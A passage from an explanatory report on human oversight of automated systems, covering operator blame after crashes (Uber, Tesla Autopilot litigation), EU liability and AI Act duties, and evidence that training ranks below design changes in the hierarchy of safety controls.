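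In this case, selection, three weeks of training, tests and a salary were not enough for someone whom nobody was checking. Like Walter Huang's crash, it is only one case, so it can't show how often training works.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it extended the training and required operators to renew their certification every year. It also put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber made these changes together and initially tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so it is impossible to tell from later results how much the extra training contributed.

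An inspector applying a rule like Article 26(2) to Uber before the crash would have found a trained, tested operator with full authority to brake. The inspector would have discovered how little the company helped the operator stay attentive only by asking what it did with its videos. An employer that logs how long its recruiters spend on each CV but never looks at the logs has much the same problem.

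## Who is blamed after warnings and training

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had received three weeks of training, which did not prevent Elaine Herzberg's death but made it hard for the operator to claim ignorance. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. An Arizona prosecutor had found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, although the NTSB later listed the company's poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

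Some critics of human oversight argue that warnings and training generally move responsibility from the people who design a system to the people who watch it.

### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for an operator who had limited control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming only the operator protects the technology's reputation.

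One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of how much water was left, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error".

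Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also describes how rules can direct blame towards the operator. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has worked as certified, and only the pilot can have failed. A manual that tells drivers to supervise at all times can have a similar effect, because the driver should have caught any error the car makes.

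Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. This suggests that training could increase the blame on operators, since it is easier to say that a trained person should have known. Elish does not test that idea.

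The argument rests on a few well-known accidents and mostly concerns American news coverage, not court decisions, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is. The operators also made real mistakes. The Uber operator was watching television, and it is reasonable to blame her for that, though harder to defend blaming only her.

### Oversight as a reason to accept a weak system

Green (2021) makes a related argument about public bodies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

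Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies assume. He also argues that requiring it anyway gives officials and the public false confidence in algorithms that agencies should improve or abandon, and shifts accountability from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

A Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, illustrates the first problem. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have barred the scores until the tool improved. Judges who received the list still had to work out which scores were wrong, and they had no obvious way to do so.

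The second problem arose in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed how police had used it. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet according to Green, the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it.

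These cases show that officials sometimes use human oversight in this way, but not how often they do so or whether they would have rejected the same systems without an oversight rule. Green's view of overseers is also rather bleak, though Green acknowledges that staff using a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors.

Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Green instead proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. The agency would then have to defend its choice of system before anyone could blame an overseer.

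### How the public assigns blame

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested how people judge a driver whose car suddenly hands back control. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of 238. Each person read one of five stories in which a car drove itself successfully for a long time, met a situation it could not handle, and signalled for the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to take over and crashed.

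In one story the driver had been watching carefully. In the others the driver had been distracted, briefly or for a long time, either deliberately, for example by reading news on the car's screen, or because their mind had wandered. Participants rated out of 100 how aware the driver was, how able they were to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were.

Participants rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They recognised that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to act, but did not shift blame to the manufacturer as a result. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than the attentive one (99% interval 0.3 to 21.5). Drivers whose minds had wandered received about as much blame as those who had chosen to do something else.

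Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because automation itself makes people less able to respond. But being less able to respond does not always reduce blame. Most people would blame a drunk driver more for a crash, even though drinking made the driver less able to avoid it, because the driver chose to drink. The same reasoning applies to someone who reads the news while supervising a car, but much less to a driver whose attention drifts during a dull task. The equal blame for mind-wandering is therefore the more troubling result.

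Some participants cited the manual to justify their answers, saying drivers should know what is expected of them. This fits the claim that warnings move blame to users, but the study did not vary what the driver had been told, so it can't show that warnings or training increased the blame. The participants were also young (median age 25), and about four in five of those recruited had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. They may have underestimated how hard it is to supervise one.

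### Why a warning does not excuse a design

American product law treats a dangerous design and an inadequate warning as separate defects, so a company can give an excellent warning and still be liable for the design.

The rule's best-known statement is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which many courts consult. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it has to do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Warnings may not reach users, and users who receive them may be inattentive or have little motivation to comply, as in the driver research. The 1965 Restatement had let sellers assume that people would read and follow warnings.

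In a 1978 Massachusetts case, a worker lost a foot in the compacting machinery of a rubbish truck. The state's highest court held that a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent.

The rule applies only if the safer design is reasonable, given its cost and any new dangers it creates. If no such design exists, a good warning is normally enough. States differ in how they define a defect. Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Warnings can help a manufacturer under the first test, because they influence what consumers expect.

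### What the driver in Benavides v. Tesla knew

A jury considered these rules in a case about a Florida crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. The car's cruise control limited it to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo as they stood beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

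The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the warnings McGee was given. Each time he turned on Autosteer, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The electronic manual warned that Autosteer was only for use on highways and limited-access roads by a fully attentive driver, though the parties disputed whether he had read it. About a minute before the crash, the car alerted him that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

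McGee admitted knowing that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he was responsible for watching the road. He told the emergency operator, "I was looking down." He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

But McGee also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. He knew his duty and still overestimated the system, much like the people in the AAA Foundation's marketing experiment. The car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the car's emergency braking.

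The car's records also showed that the warnings were not working on this driver. McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue with Autopilot on. On his last trip, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. According to the District Court, Tesla did not give him further training or significantly restrict his use of the system. A company that collects this information has a weaker case that its warnings were enough.

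### How the court and jury divided the fault

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the driver, McGee, had caused the crash. In June 2025 she let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The claim about inadequate warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks described in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

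The judge held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective because drivers could turn it on where it was not designed to work, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints, reports that she also thought the name "Autopilot" could be confusing and the manual's warnings were more like instructions.

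At the trial, the automation researcher Missy Cummings testified for the victims. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025), she said Tesla knew before the crash that drivers were ignoring its warnings. She also said other carmakers already used *geofencing*, which stops a feature from working on unsuitable roads.

Tesla had a serious argument about causation. Cummings had conceded before the trial that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

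In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to roughly $243 million. McGee was not a defendant in this trial because the victims had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

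The jury did not hold McGee solely responsible, despite the warnings and his admissions. But it accepted the claims about both the design and the warnings, so we can't tell from the verdict whether Tesla would still have lost with better warnings.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The case was still pending after business groups and three states filed briefs in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

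The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with other industry groups in support of Tesla, argues against the verdict. The victims' lawyers had proposed three safer designs: geofencing, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The brief argues that none of these designs was standard in 2019, and that the braking system could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there. It adds that a manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, such as looking for a phone while speeding towards a junction.

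The point about braking is fair, but it doesn't apply to geofencing or driver monitoring, and a feature can be a reasonable precaution before it becomes standard. The danger was also less obvious to someone who believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The industry groups also warn that Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance, and that verdicts like this will discourage safer technology. That would be harmful if the technology prevents more crashes than it causes. The concern is more convincing for emergency braking, which backs up a person who is driving, than for a system that makes it easier to stop paying attention.

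They also argue that adding more warnings will lead consumers to ignore them altogether. If so, that is also a reason not to rely heavily on the warnings Tesla already gave.

In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages against Tesla over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. The Chamber wants the Eleventh Circuit to follow that decision. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit, applied to Tesla's share of the losses, would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

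### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, as well as cars. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take its instructions into account, but according to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under the preamble includes some misuse, such as a machine user losing concentration. A carmaker or AI provider would therefore find it hard to argue that an inattentive overseer was unforeseeable.

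The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation a manufacturer owes them, but someone else's fault cannot. Suppose a defective car and an inattentive driver together injure a pedestrian, who loses €300,000, and a court considers the driver two-thirds to blame. The manufacturer still owes the pedestrian the full €300,000, though national law may let it recover part of that from the driver. If the driver had suffered the same loss, the court could reduce the driver's compensation to €100,000 or to nothing.

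This rule would protect hospital patients. If a defective AI system and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can claim the whole loss from the system's manufacturer, even if the radiologist was trained.

The directive does much less for a job applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not a lost job opportunity or discrimination alone. An applicant whom a system wrongly ranks last would have to rely on other law, for example by suing the employer for discrimination.

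### What a training record changes

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so claims against organisations that use AI depend largely on national law, where a training record can matter a great deal.

Under Germany's Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability for harm an employee unlawfully causes by showing that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care. Evidence of good training would support that defence, although it would not help against a claim for breach of contract. French employers generally have no equivalent defence, so a training certificate could protect an employer in Germany but make little difference to a victim's claim in France.

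Within the organisation, a training record can shift the blame for a system's failure to an employee. Suppose a recruiter attends a session on how the AI misreads foreign qualifications, then misses one of its errors. The employer can use the attendance record to show that the recruiter knew about the problem, and the vendor can show that its instructions described it. Neither document shows whether the recruiter had enough time to check or whether the vendor could have fixed the error.

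But the record is also evidence about the employer. A course on misread qualifications proves that the employer knew about them, which makes it harder to defend giving the recruiter only an afternoon to review 200 CVs. Similarly, McGee's strikeouts were evidence both of his carelessness and of what Tesla could have known about it.

### Duties on employers and the standing to refuse

Articles 4 and 26(2) of the AI Act bind organisations rather than individual overseers, so the Act's training duties do not obviously shift responsibility downwards. If an employer puts an untrained or powerless recruiter in charge of a high-risk system, the employer is in breach, not the recruiter.

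Pilots in a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues did no better when told they would be held accountable, which weakens the case for blaming overseers as a way to make them more careful. A penalty on the employer has more ways to improve oversight, because the employer can change the workload and the software as well as the training.

Training can also strengthen the overseer's position. A recruiter who knows that the system misreads foreign degrees can give a manager a specific reason for rejecting its ranking, which is more persuasive than a vague suspicion. If the recruiter puts the objection in writing and the manager overrules it, the employer will find it hard to blame the recruiter later.

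How often this happens probably depends more on the workplace than on the course. EU whistleblower law protects staff who report breaches of the AI Act, but a recruiter who merely disagrees with a ranking isn't reporting a breach. An employer could record, alongside each training certificate, how much time the recruiter had for each file and what managers did when the recruiter disagreed with the system. An investigator could then check whether a missed error was due to the recruiter or to how the employer had organised the job.

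## Where training ranks among safety measures

An employer whose staff keep missing an AI system's errors can retrain them, reorganize their work, or change the system. Workplace-safety specialists have long faced similar choices with machines and chemicals. They often rank the options using the *hierarchy of controls*, which puts removing a hazard first and relying on people's behavior near the bottom.

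### The five levels

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US institute for occupational safety research, describes five levels, listed below from most to least preferred. The last two columns apply them to a driver-assistance system and to an AI system that recommends whether a public agency should approve benefit claims, with a caseworker confirming each recommendation.

| Level | In a workplace | Driver-assistance system | AI that screens benefit claims |
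|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Stop using a toxic chemical | Sell the car without the feature | Have caseworkers assess claims without AI |
| Substitution: use something safer | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Offer only emergency braking | Let the AI recommend approvals but never refusals |
| Engineering controls: keep the hazard away from people | Barriers, ventilation | Block the feature on unsuitable roads | Withhold the recommendation when a claim's data conflict |
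| Administrative controls: change how people work | Training, job rotation, rest breaks | Manuals, lessons | Training, smaller caseloads, second reviews |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | Seat belts | No close equivalent, though a fast appeal limits the harm |

The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. According to NIOSH, the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A guard over a saw protects even a tired worker, but training on the saw helps only if the worker acts on it every time.

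Some measures are hard to classify. Driver monitoring is equipment, but it works by getting the driver to look up, so it still depends on the driver. Human oversight is largely an administrative control, since an agency doesn't prevent the AI's mistakes but relies on a caseworker to catch them. Training the caseworker therefore strengthens a measure that already ranks fairly low.

Elimination is also less clearly the best option for AI than for a toxic chemical. Somebody still has to decide the claims, and caseworkers make mistakes without the AI too. If they would wrongly refuse more people without it, removing it would increase the harm.

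NIOSH acknowledges that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process, although they may be the simplest and cheapest during design. Engineering controls can cost more than training at first but tend to cost less to run. An agency that has already bought its software therefore has a practical reason to choose training, even if the vendor could have prevented the problem more cheaply.

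### The same order in EU law

Article 9(5) of the AI Act contains a similar ranking for providers of high-risk systems. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must:

- eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible
- where appropriate, adopt mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate
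- give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training

The article does not explicitly require providers to take these steps in order. But the second step covers only risks that the first cannot eliminate, so a provider could hardly skip a feasible design fix and offer training instead. Under Article 14(2), human oversight is similarly a measure particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

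*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal analysis of the draft Act, relates this list to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. In the guide, inherently safe design comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies the same ranking to the most advanced AI models.

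EU machinery law is more explicit. Manufacturers must first design out hazards, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users and specify any training they need. For example, they can't leave a blade exposed and rely on a manual to keep users safe.

These rules mainly bind the company that makes the product. The 2022 analysis notes that the draft Act specified no risk-reduction measures for when a system is in use, and Article 9 still applies to providers. Article 26 will require the benefits agency to appoint trained overseers, but Article 9 does not require it to consider a safer way of using the AI before doing so.

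### Article 4 without the higher levels

Article 4, the AI-literacy duty, requires only a measure near the bottom of the hierarchy. This fits the ranking when Article 9 also applies, because the provider must then address the design. But Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, and most AI systems are not high-risk. A housing office that uses a chatbot to draft letters must support its staff's AI literacy, but the Act generally doesn't require anyone to make the chatbot less likely to get the letters wrong.

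The timetable creates the same gap for high-risk systems, because Article 4 already applies but Article 9 will not cover systems that screen benefit claims until December 2027. But the Act's bans on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, are a form of elimination, and they took effect at the same time as Article 4.

Article 4 on its own therefore departs from the usual order, but this is not necessarily a mistake. The hierarchy ranks ways of dealing with a hazard and doesn't require a redesign for every small one. A short course may be a proportionate response to a chatbot that occasionally writes a clumsy letter, but it is a poor one if the letters give tenants the wrong date for an eviction hearing. An office that had complied with Article 4 might still not distinguish between these two cases.

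### Testing the ranking

*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, a study of the hierarchy of controls in healthcare, describes the hierarchy as ranking controls by their "presumed" effectiveness. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) compared this ranking with the results of 100 studies and found that the results largely supported it.

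Engineering controls had the strongest effects, reducing the odds of injury by 72% in the short term (odds ratio 0.28, 95% interval 0.10–0.75). In one study of West Virginia loggers, companies that began using tree-cutting machines for some work previously done with chainsaws had 73% lower odds of injury than the rest of the industry. In another, a programme that gave company representatives eight hours of training, together with site visits and incentives, had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.00), although the interval of 0.44 to 2.27 is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

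Engineering controls also tended to work better when workers could not avoid using them. In one study, needlestick injuries fell by 51% after safer devices replaced ordinary needles. At a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by 22%.

Laws showed a similar pattern. American legislation requiring safer needles reduced needlestick injuries by about a third. A 1999 rule on safety training for miners is a closer parallel to Article 4. Monforton and Windsor (2010), in *An impact evaluation of a federal mine safety training regulation*, analysed injuries at 7,998 surface mines from 1995 to 2006. Permanently disabling injuries became much less common, but injuries of other severities did not show the same decline. Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that the training requirement alone had not meaningfully reduced injuries.

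These comparisons probably make engineering controls look somewhat more effective than they are. Researchers often judge a new device by the injuries it was designed to prevent, whereas training often aims to prevent accidents of every kind. For example, better disposal containers for needles and blades cut the odds of injuries involving the containers by 82%, but cut the odds of all injuries from sharp objects by only 15%. Similarly, fixing one error in a benefits system would leave the others in place. Only about a third of the 100 studies were of high quality, and none of the hazards described here resembles a wrong recommendation on a screen.

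Training did work in at least one case. Swedish telephone repair workers who received nearly eight hours of driver training had 40% lower odds of an accident over two years. The course took place mostly in real traffic and included "commentary driving", in which drivers describe the road aloud. It may have worked because it made them practise paying attention, but one study isn't enough to establish that.

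### Safer behavior without fewer injuries

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence on what safety training changes. It covers 22 randomized trials published between 1996 and 2007 and assesses effects on behavior and health separately, using the better-quality trials that compared trained workers with untrained ones.

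The median effect on behavior was large, at 1.09 standard deviations. If behavior scores follow a bell curve, the average trained worker did better than about 86% of untrained workers. The median effect on health, which included injuries, illnesses and symptoms, was −0.04, or practically zero.

One trial shows how both can be true. Danish care home workers whose hands were often wet at work learned to protect their skin. Their behavior improved by 0.42 standard deviations, but the condition of their skin improved by only 0.05. In the Penn State driving experiments, the effect seemed to stop at an earlier step, since drivers who knew more did not make better decisions.

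Robson and colleagues called the evidence on health "insufficient", which is a weaker claim than saying that training has no effect. They had only five trials. The negative figures came from two trials of office ergonomics in which workers reported their own aches, while the three on other hazards found small benefits. The behavior result also has weaknesses, because half of its six trials relied on workers' answers to questionnaires.

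Of the 34 courses whose number of sessions was known, 23 had only one session, much like the AI-literacy training many employers are likely to buy. The review team recommended that employers keep training their workers but also consider other measures when they deal with a risk.

### More engaging courses

Better teaching might make training more effective. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies covering 20,991 people. It compared passive methods, such as lectures and videos, with more interactive ones and with hands-on practice. Methods that required more active participation produced more learning and larger reductions in accidents, illnesses and injuries.

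Robson and colleagues were less convinced. They noted that when Burke's team counted only studies with a comparison group, the effect on health was small and limited to the most engaging courses. Burke's team averaged the results for each type of course across many studies, so differences between the workers or their jobs could have affected the comparison. Robson's team used trials that tested a more engaging course directly against a less engaging one. This is a fairer test, but only three such trials measured behavior well enough to be included, and they found almost no difference.

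A later analysis may partly explain the disagreement. Burke (2011) reports that across 113 studies, hands-on training was considerably more effective than lectures or web courses when the hazard was severe, such as an explosion, but about equally effective when it was mild. Burke attributes the difference to the dread workers feel when practising for a frightening event makes them realise it could hurt them.

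A caseworker who reviews benefit claims is in no physical danger, so this advantage may be smaller. An employer could try to create some of it by having caseworkers meet people who lost their income after a wrong refusal. Practice with real errors may also help for a different reason, since students who had seen an automated aid fail later checked it more carefully than those who had only been warned.

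### The stop button needs a trained user

The levels often depend on one another, though ranking them can make them look like alternatives. A stop button, for example, is useless if nobody knows when to press it. In the study where needlestick injuries fell by half, staff learned to use the safer devices before the old ones were removed. Dyreborg and colleagues write that training plays an essential part in safety but is "not effective in the absence of other efforts".

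This is a good argument for requiring training, but not for requiring only training, because a trained caseworker still needs enough time and authority.

Training and design can also substitute for each other. If the vendor fixes the fault that causes most wrong refusals, the agency has less need for a course on spotting them.

### A better course or fewer errors?

Suppose that the benefits system wrongly recommends refusing 1,000 claims a year. All the figures in this example are invented. The agency's course reaches 90% of caseworkers, and 70% of those learn what they need to know. They pay enough attention to notice 50% of the errors they see, and act in time on 60% of those they notice. The number of errors they catch is:

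1,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 189

The other 811 people wrongly lose their benefits. The agency could buy a better course that reaches everyone and successfully teaches 90% of them, or the vendor could halve the number of errors by changing the design.

| | System errors | Share caught | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current course | 1,000 | 18.9% | 811 |
| Better course | 1,000 | 27.0% | 730 |
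| Design change, current course | 500 | 18.9% | about 406 |
| Design change and better course | 500 | 27.0% | 365 |

The better course prevents 81 wrong refusals and the design change prevents about 405, so the design change is better value unless it costs more than about five times as much as the course. Training alone would match it only if caseworkers caught 59% of the errors. Even a course that reached every caseworker and taught them perfectly would raise that share to only 30%, unless it also improved their attention or their ability to act in time.

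The example assumes that people who haven't learned the lesson catch nothing, and it ignores correct recommendations that caseworkers wrongly reject. It also assumes, optimistically, that they stay equally alert when errors become rarer. If the share of errors they notice fell from 50% to 30% after the design change, about 443 wrong refusals would remain. If they stopped catching errors altogether, 500 would remain, still far fewer than with the better course.

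The result depends on how many errors the design change prevents. If it prevented only 10% of them, 730 wrong refusals would remain, the same number as with the better training course. An agency that can't alter the vendor's software might achieve that 10% by switching off recommendations for the type of claim the system most often gets wrong, if caseworkers assess those claims more accurately on their own.
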